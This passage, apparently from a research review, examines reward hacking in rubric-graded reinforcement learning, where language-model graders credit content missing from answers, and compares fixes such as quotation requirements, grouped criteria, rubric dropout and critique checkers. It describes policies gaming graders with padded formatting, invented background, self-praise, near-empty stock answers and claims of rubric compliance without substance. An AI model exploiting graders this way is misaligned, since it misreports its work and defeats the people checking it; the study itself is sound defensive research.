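The gap is normally negative, because the answers are more probable under the policy when it can see the rubric. If the averages were −0.5 with the rubric and −1.3 without it, the gap would be −0.8. A gap that moves towards zero means the policy has become more likely to write answers that meet the rubric when it cannot see the rubric. False credits should not have this effect, because they reward answers that leave out the required content.

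In all four runs, the gap tracked the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. Under the weak grader, the gap stopped closing or reversed partway through training, at about the time the panel's score peaked. The training reward peaked at or near the last step, so it did not reveal this change. A developer could use the gap to decide when to stop a run, but not to identify which credits were false.

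### Higher rubric scores and worse answers

False credits stayed roughly constant with the strong grader, but the medical answers still got worse in some respects. Graders using the rubric preferred the trained model, while graders without it preferred the untrained one. They split this way on 304 of the 432 questions where neither kind of panel tied.

The graders without a rubric also rated the answers on scales from 1 to 7:

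| Quality | Untrained model | Trained with the strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. The policy met 42.5% of the criteria that require some content to be present, up from 27.6%, and the largest gain was on safety disclaimers, which rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. On criteria about errors or things to avoid, it fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. These criteria carried less than a tenth of the points, so improving on them could add little to the score.

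When the policy's answer met more of a question's content criteria, it tended to contain more false claims. The share of claims that were false was almost unrelated to the number of criteria met. The policy seems to have made more errors mostly because its answers made more claims.

The size of the drop in ratings depends partly on the graders' instructions. The graders without a rubric were instructed to count false claims and to rate a long answer with several errors below a short, fully accurate one. That is a reasonable preference in medicine, but the two models' answers differed in almost exactly this way, so a neutral prompt might have produced a smaller gap. On HealthBench questions, where more of the rubric concerns faults, the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points, compared with 1.02 on the main collection.

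Better grading reduced the drop in overall ratings. On one panel member's scale, the rating in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weak grader and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, the drop shrank from 1.65 to 0.31.

### How far to trust the panel

Every exploitation rate above depends on the judgement of three language models. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models' judgements with those of medical and science experts on about 3,200 criteria per subject, using macro-F1, a balanced measure of agreement that is 100 for a perfect match. The models scored between 79.4 and 81.3, within the range of agreement between human experts on such tasks.

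On the same test, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5. The two training graders are four to six points apart when measured against experts, but 9 to 16 points apart in agreement with the panel. The two measures are not directly comparable, and the experts marked answers written by a different model. Even so, some of the strong grader's low exploitation rate may come from reading answers the way the panel does.

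Three models also provide fewer than three independent opinions. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading graders made such similar errors that together they were worth about two independent votes. A policy can exploit errors that graders share. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies trained with graders that reason before answering earned high scores from a separate "gold-standard" grader by writing answers that misled it. These answers also scored well with other graders on a popular benchmark. The gold-standard grader was GPT-OSS-120B, which was also the strong grader in medicine and science. A flat exploitation rate could therefore mean either that the policy found nothing to exploit or that what it found also fooled the panel.

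Finally, each configuration had one training run, and the published error bars cover the choice of test questions but not variation between runs. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained two larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, on the medical questions with the weak grader. Both policies' exploitation rates also began near 39% and climbed by about 25 points, which is the best evidence that the result would repeat. All three policies belong to the Qwen2.5 family, however, and the field relies heavily on Qwen models, which Gupta and Joshi found in 44 of the 46 studies in their survey that train a policy.

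The evidence also covers few graders. According to *Judging the Judges* (2026), work on rubric rewards generally treats the training grader as a fixed implementation detail and usually uses a single model. With only two graders, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B, it is hard to tell whether accuracy or some other difference between them explains the different results.

### One run in sixteen

*When the Judge Gets Played* describes an exploit that its developer was not looking for. The project trained four models with four reward mixes each, for 16 runs in total. In one run, Qwen3-4B, a policy with 4 billion parameters, trained only on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, and GPT-4o graded its answers with the long SimpleQA prompt.

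After about 400 steps, the share of the policy's SimpleQA answers that GPT-4o marked correct jumped from about 5% to about 95%. The policy had never trained on SimpleQA. There was no similar jump in any of the other 15 runs.

The developer checked whether the answers contained the reference answer or its main words. On a fixed set of 150 SimpleQA questions, GPT-4o marked 31.3% correct, or 47 answers, but only 6.7% of all answers, or 10, contained the reference. Before training, the figures had been 5.3% and 8.0%. The policy had learned no new facts that this check could detect. Of the 47 answers marked correct, about 40 lacked the reference. (The account's summary says that 6.7% of the "correct" answers contained it, but by its own table the share was about 15%.)

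The grader was making the same mistakes repeatedly, so chance in the grading does not explain this. Five rounds of grading the same SimpleQA answers gave scores between 32.0% and 34.0%, and at least 95% of items got the same grade every time.

The policy had learned a style in which answers were longer than in other runs and had headings, bullet points and bold text. On HotpotQA, 55% of its answers also had a section of made-up background, compared with at most 13% in any other run. This invented background could make a wrong answer more convincing even in plain text, so the exploit did not depend only on layout.

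#### The 95% and the 31.3%

The training curve and the table differ by more than 60 points for what should be the same policy on the same benchmark. The results for HotpotQA also differ, at about 95% on the curve and 50.7% in the table. The account's only explanation is that the table is a cleaner snapshot from the end of training.

The sample size can't explain the gap. With 150 questions, sampling error would rarely shift a score of 31% by more than about 8 points, and repeated grading shifted it by about one point. The policy may have used the exploit less after the peak, or the two evaluations may have generated answers with different settings. Both figures are far above the policy's initial 5%, so the exploit is real, but its size is uncertain.

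#### The reformatting test

The developer tested whether layout alone raised the scores by having GPT-4o rewrite answers with headings and bullet points, without changing their content, and then grade them again. The developer repeated the rewriting with a second OpenAI model.

| Answers from | Questions | Original | Rewritten by GPT-4o | Rewritten by second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained policy | SimpleQA | 5.3% | 17.3% | 20.0% |
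| Exploiting policy | SimpleQA | 31.3% | 41.3% | 30.0% |
| Untrained policy | HotpotQA | 24.0% | 31.3% | 36.0% |
| Exploiting policy | HotpotQA | 50.7% | 46.7% | 45.3% |

The untrained policy's scores rose each time, as expected if GPT-4o favours structured answers. The exploiting policy gained nothing in three of the four comparisons, perhaps because its answers already had the style the grader scored highest. But on SimpleQA, GPT-4o's rewriting raised the exploiting policy's score by 10 points, nearly as much as it raised the untrained policy's, which does not fit the account's statement that the exploiting policy "barely moves".

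A more serious problem with the test is that the models that did the rewriting probably store many facts that a model of 4 billion parameters does not. If one of them corrected a wrong name while adding a heading, the score would rise because the answer had become right. The second model's rewriting raised the untrained policy's scores more than GPT-4o's did, which could be because it stores more facts or because it formats better. Counting the reference answers present before and after rewriting would have helped to settle this, as would using a simple program that only adds headings.

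#### The shorter prompt

The developer then replaced the SimpleQA prompt with a five-line prompt for judging whether the answer means the same as the reference, and saw no further exploitation in many later runs. This might suggest that the long prompt, with its many clauses on tolerance, had caused the problem.

The evidence that the new prompt fixed the problem is weak. Under the old prompt, 15 of 16 runs were fine. If one run in 16 goes wrong, there is a 52% chance that 10 more runs would all be fine with no change to the prompt, and a 27% chance that 20 would. It would take 47 clean runs to bring that chance below 5%, and the account does not give the number of clean runs under the new prompt. The new grader also had no randomness in its replies and no third verdict of "not attempted". A better test would train the same policy on the same questions several times with each prompt.

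Other results also make it unlikely that the prompt's length was the cause. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared prompts on fixed answers, the longest one usually led graders to accept fewer wrong answers. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) also used the SimpleQA prompt with GPT-4o for training. It warns about the grader model rather than the prompt, because less capable models may accept wrong answers that are excessively long.

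### Near-empty answers

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, July 2025) describes a training run in which the policy's outputs shrank to fewer than 30 tokens of stock phrasing, with no solution. The grader, Qwen2.5-72B, kept marking them correct even though it had the reference answer for comparison.

A range of graders then received ten contentless answers to questions from five sets. Some open models accepted these answers more than 60% of the time, and GPT-4o accepted them up to 35% of the time. Larger graders were often easier to fool than medium-sized ones.

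Crediting these answers is not charitable reading, because an answer that says nothing has no unstated meaning to recover. The grader sees the question and the reference, and may be judging whether the reference is right instead of judging the answer. Whatever the cause, a developer can reject empty answers with a simple program, but recognising vague ones, such as "take appropriate steps", requires a reader.

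Later work has reproduced the collapse and shown that it depends on the random seed. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that trained a policy against a yes-or-no grader ten times, changing only the seed. Five of the runs collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly onto empty outputs, so a single run could easily have missed the problem.

Graders were still crediting missing content in 2026. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) tested graders on responses from which the final answer was missing. They accepted between 11.5% and 15.1% of these, depending on the set-up, although one that accepted 15.1% was about 95% accurate on ordinary responses. A newer grader can also reject almost every kind of contentless answer but often accept one. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried 14 kinds on 471 mathematics problems. Qwen3.6-35B accepted one kind on 84.7%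 of the problems and hardly ever accepted the others, while Qwen3.8-27B accepted no kind on more than 1.5%.

### Why only some policies find a weakness

Lyu and colleagues also trained a small policy in 36 runs against seven graders. The policy exploited the grader in 12 runs, all of which used hard questions and a policy in which the researchers had planted the behaviour during earlier training. In each of those 12 runs, the policy first exploited the weakness with the highest product of two rates: how often the policy initially produced answers that exploited it, and how often the grader accepted them. In three runs without planted behaviour, the policy did not exploit the grader in 300 steps.

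This may be why a flaw in GPT-4o affected only one of 16 runs. All the runs on factual questions used the same grader, but perhaps only one policy wrote enough answers in the rewarded style for training to reinforce it. A clean run is therefore also weak evidence about the grader, because another policy may start with different habits.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted weaknesses in the reward instead of habits in the policy. They added a bonus to an ordinary rubric score whenever an answer had an irrelevant feature, such as certain words, a set layout, blessings or self-praise. Because the bonus was separate, they always knew the score without it. They trained eight policies, one for each pairing of four features with two sets of tasks.

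In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to collect the bonus while the ordinary score stalled or fell. This took between 68 and 478 training steps. Policies found a feature sooner when it tended to occur in good answers, presumably because training was already reinforcing those answers. Wang and colleagues suspect that in the other two runs the feature was too rare for the policy to come across it.

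By this logic, a model could easily discover vague reassurance in medical answers during training, since good answers often reassure the patient too. The damage could also be large. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8 and ordinary training raised it to 47.4, but a policy trained with a bonus for self-praise ended at 36.1. These figures come from single runs with an artificial bonus, which rewards the behavior more consistently than a grader's occasional misreading would.

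### An accurate extractor that trained badly

If graders that credit missing content do so much damage, the natural response is to choose whichever grader reads answers most accurately. A small exploratory experiment from 2026 gives a reason to check that choice in training. It used a policy with half a billion parameters, school mathematics problems and three simple programs for finding the answer in a solution:

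- The lenient program accepted a solution if the right number appeared anywhere in it, like the "any part" rule.
- The last-number program took the final number in the text.
- The strict program took only a number inside the answer tags that the question had asked for.

On 500 solutions, the last-number program matched the policy's actual answers most closely. Its F1 score, which balances missed answers against false ones and is 1 for a perfect program, was 0.94, compared with 0.81 for the lenient program and 0.47 for the strict one. Each program was then used as the reward in a short training run, and a separate language model checked the resulting policies on 50 new problems.

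| Reward | Correct answers out of 50 |
|---|---|
| No training | 23 |
| Lenient | 23 |
| Last number | 16 |
| Strict | 24 |

The most faithful program had produced the worst policy, but each program had only one run, and a difference of seven problems out of 50 could easily be chance. The order also changed when the policies generated text with some randomness, as in training. The last-number policy then came second of the three and beat the untrained model.

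During the strict program's run, the score it reported rose from 10% to 27%, while the share of solutions with the required tags rose from 42% to 89%. Most of the apparent progress in mathematics came from the policy learning to supply the tags, because the program had been rejecting right answers that lacked them.

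## Changes to the grader that limit credit for unstated content

The most direct way to stop a grader from crediting content missing from an answer is to make it point to the text that earns the credit. The best-documented example of why this is needed is a policy that learned to praise its own answers.

### Requiring a quotation

In *OPD Before RL*, Wang and colleagues trained two science policies in different ways before reinforcement learning. The first imitated answers from a larger model, which had seen the rubric and was told to maximise the score without mentioning the rubric. The second, the comparison policy, wrote its own answers and learned from the probabilities the larger model gave to each next word. During reinforcement learning, Qwen3-32B rewarded both policies by grading their answers against rubrics.

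By step 600, the first policy routinely described its answers as factual, complete or in line with the rubric without supplying the content. In 41.2% of its groups of eight answers, all eight got full marks on the rubric, so the rubric score gave the policy no differences to learn from. On the physics question mentioned at the start, its empty declaration scored 1.0, while the comparison policy's answer, which contained the formulas, scored 0.648.

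Wang and colleagues searched both policies' answers for such claims. They had Qwen3-32B grade the flagged answers again, with instructions to give no credit for claims alone and to quote supporting text for each content criterion it marked as met.

| Policy | Answers flagged | Original score | Score after regrading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation first | 75.2% | 0.830 | 0.404 |
| Comparison | 1.7% | 0.894 | 0.889 |

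The first row is strong evidence that the claims were earning credit. The second row is weaker evidence than it appears, because unflagged answers kept their old scores. Even if every flagged answer had dropped from full marks to zero, the comparison policy's average would have fallen by only 0.017. Its actual fall of 0.005 is roughly 0.3 per flagged answer, compared with 0.57 for the first policy. The stricter prompt might also have lowered some scores among the other 98.3% of its answers had they been regraded.

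A separate comparison on new questions applied a similar rule to every answer, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. The two 7-billion-parameter policies scored 0.815 and 0.829, and the two 3-billion-parameter policies scored 0.682 and 0.735. The comparison policy still scored higher at both sizes, but by much less. The grader and the answers were different, so it's hard to say which result is closer to the truth. GPT-4o-mini's prompt was also more lenient, because it let the grader withdraw credit only when confident that the answer contained a shortcut, and let it skip the quotation by stating that the response as a whole supported the criterion.

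The new instructions lowered the first policy's score far more than the check on quotations did. Regrading with the instructions alone brought the score down to 0.422, and the check removed only another 0.018. The check cancels credit if the quotation is missing, is only a heading, or asks for an answer without giving one. It doesn't test whether the quoted words meet the criterion. If an answer said "take appropriate steps", a grader could quote those words in support of "stop the drug and see a doctor", and the quotation would pass the check.

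A good, terse answer is unlikely to lose credit under this rule. The whole sentence about the clinic, for example, fits in one quotation. An answer that makes its point gradually over several paragraphs is harder to quote, though the exception for the response as a whole could help. Wang and colleagues do not report how many deserved credits the rule removed.

They found a second exploit in a run where the larger model was not instructed to maximise the score. The model learned to write outlines. When asked why solid-state drives need no defragmentation, it wrote instructions such as "provide a quantitative example" and "discuss the performance implications", and got full marks. A search for lists of such instructions flagged 42.6% of its answers, and regrading those lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

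Wang and colleagues never used the quotation rule as a training reward. During training, the grader, Qwen3-32B, returned only true or false for each criterion, with no explanation. The results therefore show that the rule catches exploits a policy learned under another grader, but not what a policy would learn if trained with the rule.

### Training with evidence requirements

Fan and Yoon put an evidence requirement into the reward. For each criterion, their grader gives three scores between 0 and 1. Satisfaction measures whether the answer fulfils the requirement, coverage measures whether the required information or action is present, and support measures whether the answer and the permitted evidence back it up. The criterion earns the lowest of the three scores. If a criterion asks for the correct dose of 10 mg and the answer says 20 mg, coverage is high but satisfaction is zero, so the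 answer earns nothing for that criterion. An answer that only says "take appropriate steps" should fail on coverage because it doesn't name the required action.

Two more terms apply to the whole answer. One caps the reward according to how well the answer's claims are supported overall. The other can halve the reward for poor relevance, coherence or concision.

The table gives accuracy scores on the hard part of HealthBench. Dr. GRPO, the best of the alternatives tested, changes how GRPO computes its updates and has no evidence requirement.

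| Policy | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | MetaRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 10.56 | 13.28 | 13.02 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.15 | 9.72 | 10.34 |
| Gemma-e2b | 13.07 | 14.94 | 15.68 |

MetaRubric beats ordinary GRPO each time, but Dr. GRPO does too, by nearly as much. Besides the evidence checks, MetaRubric includes several other changes, such as rewriting criteria during training and adding a second version of each question with one fact altered. When Fan and Yoon removed only the evidence checks, Qwen3-4B lost 1.22 points, about half its gain over GRPO. They ran each configuration only once, so a difference of that size could be partly luck.

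It is also uncertain how well the three scores prevent the original mistake, because the deletion test described at the start used the ordinary grading prompt. MetaRubric uses GPT-5.4-mini, one of the two graders in that test, to give all three scores in one reply. If the model mistakes a remark about regional guidelines for a question about where the patient lives, it could easily give that remark a high coverage score too.

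Another way to prevent this mistake is to reword the criterion. Changing "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location" removes the grader's reason to credit the remark about regions. MetaRubric changed 45.2% of its HealthBench criteria at least once, keeping a change only if it improved agreement with a reference panel on other answers and preserved the original requirement. Yet a new policy trained on the finished rubric, without further adaptation, scored 9.04, below ordinary GRPO's 10.56. Fan and Yoon suggest that the rubric has to change along with the policy's errors. Each score comes from a single run, so I would not read much into their order, and clearer wording has not yet been shown to help on its own.

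A short, plain instruction should score well under this reward. It covers the requirement, gains slightly from the concision score, and needs no citation where the task allows the grader to rely on sound medical knowledge for support.

### Making criteria stand or fall together

Under evidence rules, the grader judges each criterion separately, and most rubric rewards then add up the points. An answer that never tells the patient to stop the tablets can recover the lost points by recommending rest, water and a symptom diary. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes a different way to combine the points, called ProRubric. Before training, a language model sorts each question's criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets all the group's criteria. Each group also has a failure clause, such as "delays urgent care",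 which cancels the group's points if it applies, even when the answer meets every criterion.

This makes the value of meeting one criterion depend on how often the others in its group are met. In a group worth 10 points, meeting one more criterion earns 1 point on average if the rest are met 10% of the time, and 9 points if they are met 90% of the time.

The effect is visible without any training. The experiment measured how many points each reward changed after edits to the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases.

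| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

A paraphrase that kept the meaning raised all three rewards by about 1 point, so changes of that size mean little. Grouping removes the credit for a bare mention, and the failure clauses heavily penalize the needless test. But deleting the most important advice in the answer still lowers the reward by only 2.2 points under ProRubric, which is a worryingly small penalty.

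The training runs used a 4-billion-parameter policy. It was scored on the ordinary rubric and on appropriateness, which was measured with physicians' criteria that the policy had never trained on.

| Reward | Rubric score | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One score for the whole checklist | 34.9 | 36.7 |
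| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for each group | 35.1 | 36.3 |

Grouping alone recovered about a third of the appropriateness lost under the weighted sum. All-or-nothing scoring doesn't seem essential, since partial credit for each group did about as well. Under the better rewards, no criterion earns points on its own. In science, keeping the original wording recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric's rewritten groups. None of these rewards brought the medical policy close to where it started.

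ProRubric does little to shorten answers. Points still add up across groups, and answers grew from 3,000 characters before training to 9,800 after it. Halving the length limit under the weighted sum made answers 42% shorter, but appropriateness rose only to 27.1.

Grouping can also increase false negatives. If a grader judged five criteria separately and wrongly rejected each one 5% of the time, independently, about 23% of groups that deserved credit would fail. ProRubric's grader gives one verdict per group, so this figure doesn't apply to it exactly. The risk is greatest for a terse answer, which states each point only once, so one over-literal reading can lose it credit for the whole group.

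### Scoring a random part of the rubric

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) count only some of the grader's verdicts, without changing the criteria or the grader. At each training step, they discard about 30% or 50% of a question's criteria at random, keeping at least three, and compare all 16 answers on the rest. A phrase that earns credit on one criterion then raises an answer's score only some of the time.

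GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards. As a stricter check, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded answers to questions from other benchmarks. These figures are averages for an 8-billion-parameter policy late in training. A criterion is "overclaimed" if GPT-4o-mini credited it and Claude did not.

| Measure | No dropout | About 30% | About 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, Claude's score | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medicine, overclaimed | 40.4% | 38.9% | 37.2% |
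| Science, Claude's score | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science, overclaimed | 37.3% | 29.8% | 29.5% |

Dropout slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. The medical score peaked at 31.2 without dropout and 31.5 with 50% dropout. In science, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with it. Discarding 60% of the medical criteria did slightly worse than discarding none. The opposite approach, giving more weight to the criteria that best separate the answers, did worse still. Each condition had only one run.

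Yang and colleagues also tried discarding similar criteria together. If three criteria require the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being discarded independently, all three are discarded only 12.5% of the time, compared with 50% when they are discarded as a block. Discarding similar criteria together further improved Claude's scores in both subjects and at all three model sizes.

Dropout can't correct a wrong verdict, though. In the earlier invented group of eight answers, a charitable grader gave the vague, soothing answers 3 points and the specific ones 2. If dropout removes the swelling criterion, the soothing answers win on reassurance, and if it removes the reassurance criterion, all the answers tie. (The example has only two criteria, so it ignores the minimum of three.) The specific answers never score higher, because the grader still accepts "take appropriate steps" whenever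 the swelling criterion is kept.

The method changes how reliably training rewards a terse answer, though not how the grader reads it. When a criterion is dropped, an answer that was ahead only on that criterion loses its advantage, while one that is slightly better on ten criteria keeps most of its lead. At step 600, GPT-4o-mini rejected at most 3.1% of the criteria that Claude accepted, so it probably seldom denied credit to good but brief answers in these runs.

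### Splitting the rubric into smaller questions

About a third of the false credits that Mahmoud and colleagues found went to answers that were missing one part of a criterion. An obvious remedy is to ask about each part separately. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a RAND report, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) tested two ways of splitting a rubric against a single prompt containing the whole rubric, using fixed answers that experts had already marked. In one, the grader judged a single listed item per call and a program added up the results. In the other, a model broke the rubric into a tree of smaller, weighted criteria.

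The figures are average distances from the experts' marks, as a fraction of the scale, so lower is better.

| Answers and method | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology questions, whole rubric | 0.120 | 0.175 | 0.263 |
| Biology questions, item by item | 0.144 | 0.148 | 0.155 |
| Records of AI agents' work, whole rubric | 0.038 | 0.105 | 0.060 |
| Records of AI agents' work, item by item | 0.086 | 0.131 | 0.081 |
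| School essays, whole rubric | 0.134 | 0.129 | 0.136 |
| School essays, tree | 0.136 | 0.167 | 0.180 |
| Replies to harmful requests, whole rubric | 0.098 | 0.146 | 0.133 |
| Replies to harmful requests, tree | 0.235 | 0.251 | 0.387 |

Splitting improved results for the two cheaper models on the biology questions and worsened them everywhere else in the table. There were only 48 biology answers, and most of the differences on them are within the margin of error. The tree method also replaced the experts' criteria and fitted its weights to synthetic answers, so splitting may not have caused the worse results.

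These results are only a reason to test splitting before adopting it. The models are old, and Dev and colleagues left out reasoning models. Average error also combines marks that are too high with marks that are too low, so we can't tell from the study whether splitting removed false credit or took marks from terse answers.

Splitting also creates a problem in training. If "stop the drug and see a doctor" becomes two criteria in a weighted sum, an answer that says only "see a doctor" earns half the points. A developer who wants the grader to check each half but give credit only when an answer contains both would have to split the question and then combine the two verdicts.

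### Graders that reason before marking

An alternative to adding new rules is to use a better grader. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* compared small graders that score immediately with small graders that reason first. Both kinds were trained to reproduce the scores of a stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B. After this training, they differed much less than before in how closely they matched the stronger grader on a fixed test.

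Policies trained with the non-reasoning graders earned ever higher rewards while their scores from the stronger grader fell. Policies trained with reasoning graders could also score highly with the stronger grader. Giving the non-reasoning graders rubrics written by the stronger grader did not close the gap. Reasoning helped only when the small graders had learned from the stronger grader's written reasoning, and more reasoning effort gave better results.

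But those high scores came from the misleading answers described in the previous section, even though the grading prompt already prohibited answers written to manipulate the score. Reasoning graders had blocked only the simpler exploits.

The study did not measure the effect on brief answers. Kou and colleagues found that more thinking often makes models read ordinary words more literally, so I would test a reasoning grader on a set of good but brief answers before using it.

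### Checking the grader's objections

A grader told to find faults may invent them. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *DeepSeekMath-V2* when they trained a model to grade mathematical proofs. The grader lists any problems and scores the proof 1 if it is complete, 0.5 if the logic is sound but there are small errors or omitted details, and 0 if there is a fatal flaw. At first its reward depended only on the format and on how close the score was to an expert's. When grading a flawed proof, it could therefore earn full reward by giving the right score and citing a fault that wasn't there.

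The remedy was a second grader, trained on experts' ratings of such critiques, that checks whether the stated faults exist and justify the score. The first grader's reward became its score accuracy multiplied by the second grader's rating, so a correct score with an invented complaint earned little. The average quality of its critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of its scores did not change. The 0.96 may be too high, because the second grader also produced these quality ratings and the first had been trained to raise them.

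Shao and colleagues applied the same idea to the model that writes the proofs. The model must assess its own proof, and its reward is 0.76 times the proof's score plus 0.24 times the quality of that assessment. The rewards below assume a correctly formatted answer whose stated reasons get full marks from the second grader, which favors the false claims.

| Proof | The writer calls it | Reward |
|---|---|---|
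| Fatally flawed | Complete | 0 |
| Fatally flawed | Fatally flawed | 0.24 |
| Sound, details omitted | Complete | 0.50 |
| Sound, details omitted | Sound, details omitted | 0.62 |
| Complete | Complete | 1.00 |

A false claim of success always earns less here than an honest admission of failure. The science policy that praised its own answers had the opposite incentive.

A terse but sound proof gets half marks. This is a deliberate trade-off, because the omitted step may be the hard one and the writer can add it in a revision. Shao and colleagues let the model revise its proof up to seven times after finding problems, and average scores on shortlisted Olympiad problems rose substantially with more rounds.

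A successor from July 2026, *AdvancedMathBench*, is more lenient about omissions. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts separate fatal errors from ones that a small correction or a little more justification would fix, and only a fatal error makes a proof invalid. They rewarded their grader for agreeing with the experts' reasons as well as their verdicts. The proofs they had chosen for marking were mostly faulty, and they worried that the grader would learn to reject too much, so they had models repair faulty proofs according to the experts' suggestions to add about 1,200 good examples.

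The finished grader reads each proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes every reading. If the readings were independent, a faulty proof with a 60% chance of passing each one would pass all eight less than 2% of the time. But a sound proof with a 97% chance of passing each one would pass all eight only 78% of the time. Both effects should be weaker in practice, because eight readings by one model share many of their mistakes. The grader scored 82.1 on a combined measure of accepting valid proofs and rejecting invalid ones, well ahead of GPT-5.5 on the same proofs. Kong and colleagues used it to score a benchmark, so it hasn't been tested with a policy that trains against it.

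They also tested general-purpose models on 888 expert-marked proofs. The last column counts a rejection only if the model's reasons agreed with the experts'.

| Grader | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Rejected for sound reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
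| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

GPT-5.5 gave wrong or incomplete reasons for about a quarter of its correct rejections. In training, such a rejection produces the right reward by luck, and it misleads a writer who tries to fix the stated problem. None of these models had both a high acceptance rate for good proofs and a high rejection rate for bad ones.

*OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) applies the same method to images, rewarding a grader of generated pictures when its explanation identifies genuine faults. Drawing a box around the fault worked better than describing it in words, probably because a box is easier to check. A quotation is the equivalent for text, and a grader could be required to supply one for each fault it alleges as well as for each merit it credits.

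### Reading the answer before seeing the criterion

All these graders can still credit an answer with content that appears only in the criterion or reference. The two-step extraction suggested earlier for Humanity's Last Exam would prevent that in rubric grading too. One model reads only the patient's question and the answer, and writes down what the answer tells the patient to do about swelling. A second model compares this note with the criterion. The first model would turn the sentence about the clinic into "stop the tablets and get seen today", but it could get only "do something about it" from "take appropriate steps". Terse answers would not lose credit for being brief as long as the first model understood them.

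Deciding what to write down is difficult because a general summary of a long answer might omit the point at issue, and a pointed question can reveal the criterion. For example, "Does the answer say to stop the drug?" reveals it, whereas "What should the patient do if their ankles swell?" does not.

In the nearest experiment, Fan and Yoon base part of the reward on whether a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, can answer multiple-choice questions after reading only the policy's answer. The questions cover facts the answer should contain, and Fan and Yoon designed the training questions so that the small model gets them wrong without the answer. This part of the reward has a weight of 0.3, against 1 for the rubric. When the policy was Qwen3-4B, the small model's accuracy on hard HealthBench questions was 34.9% with full MetaRubric training and 31.1% with ordinary GRPO. The gain is encouraging but unsurprising,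 because the policy was trained to raise that accuracy.

The reader still sees the correct option. If the answer says only "take appropriate steps" and the options are stopping the tablets, doubling the dose, ignoring the swelling and waiting a month, the reader could guess correctly because the answer implies that something needs doing. An open question would be a harder test, though someone would then have to grade the reply. Fan and Yoon kept this reader in every version of their ablation, so the reader's separate contribution is unknown.

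### Letting the writer clarify

A grader could also ask what an ambiguous phrase meant. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano proposed something similar in 2020 for debates between AI systems, where a dishonest debater can win by staying vague and shifting position later. Their cross-examination rule lets a debater question a copy of the opponent from the moment it made an earlier statement, so the copy can't tailor its replies to what came afterwards.

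For the tablet answer, the grader would ask ten copies of the policy, "Which steps?" It should not ask, "Did you mean stopping the drug?", because a policy trained to earn the point will say yes regardless. If all ten reply "stop the tablets and see a doctor", the policy had the answer and was being brief. If the replies range from cold compresses to a new prescription, it lacked the answer and the phrase was too vague to show this. This method would treat terse answers fairly, but it would require extra calls for every doubtful phrase.

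A consistent clarification deserves credit in a test of medical knowledge, but not on a criterion about what the patient reads. If training rewarded clarifications, the policy could also keep writing vague answers and clarify them only for the grader. DeepSeekMath-V2 avoids this by scoring the rewritten proof in its revision rounds. Similarly, the policy could add the missing instruction to its answer, and the grader could score the revised version.
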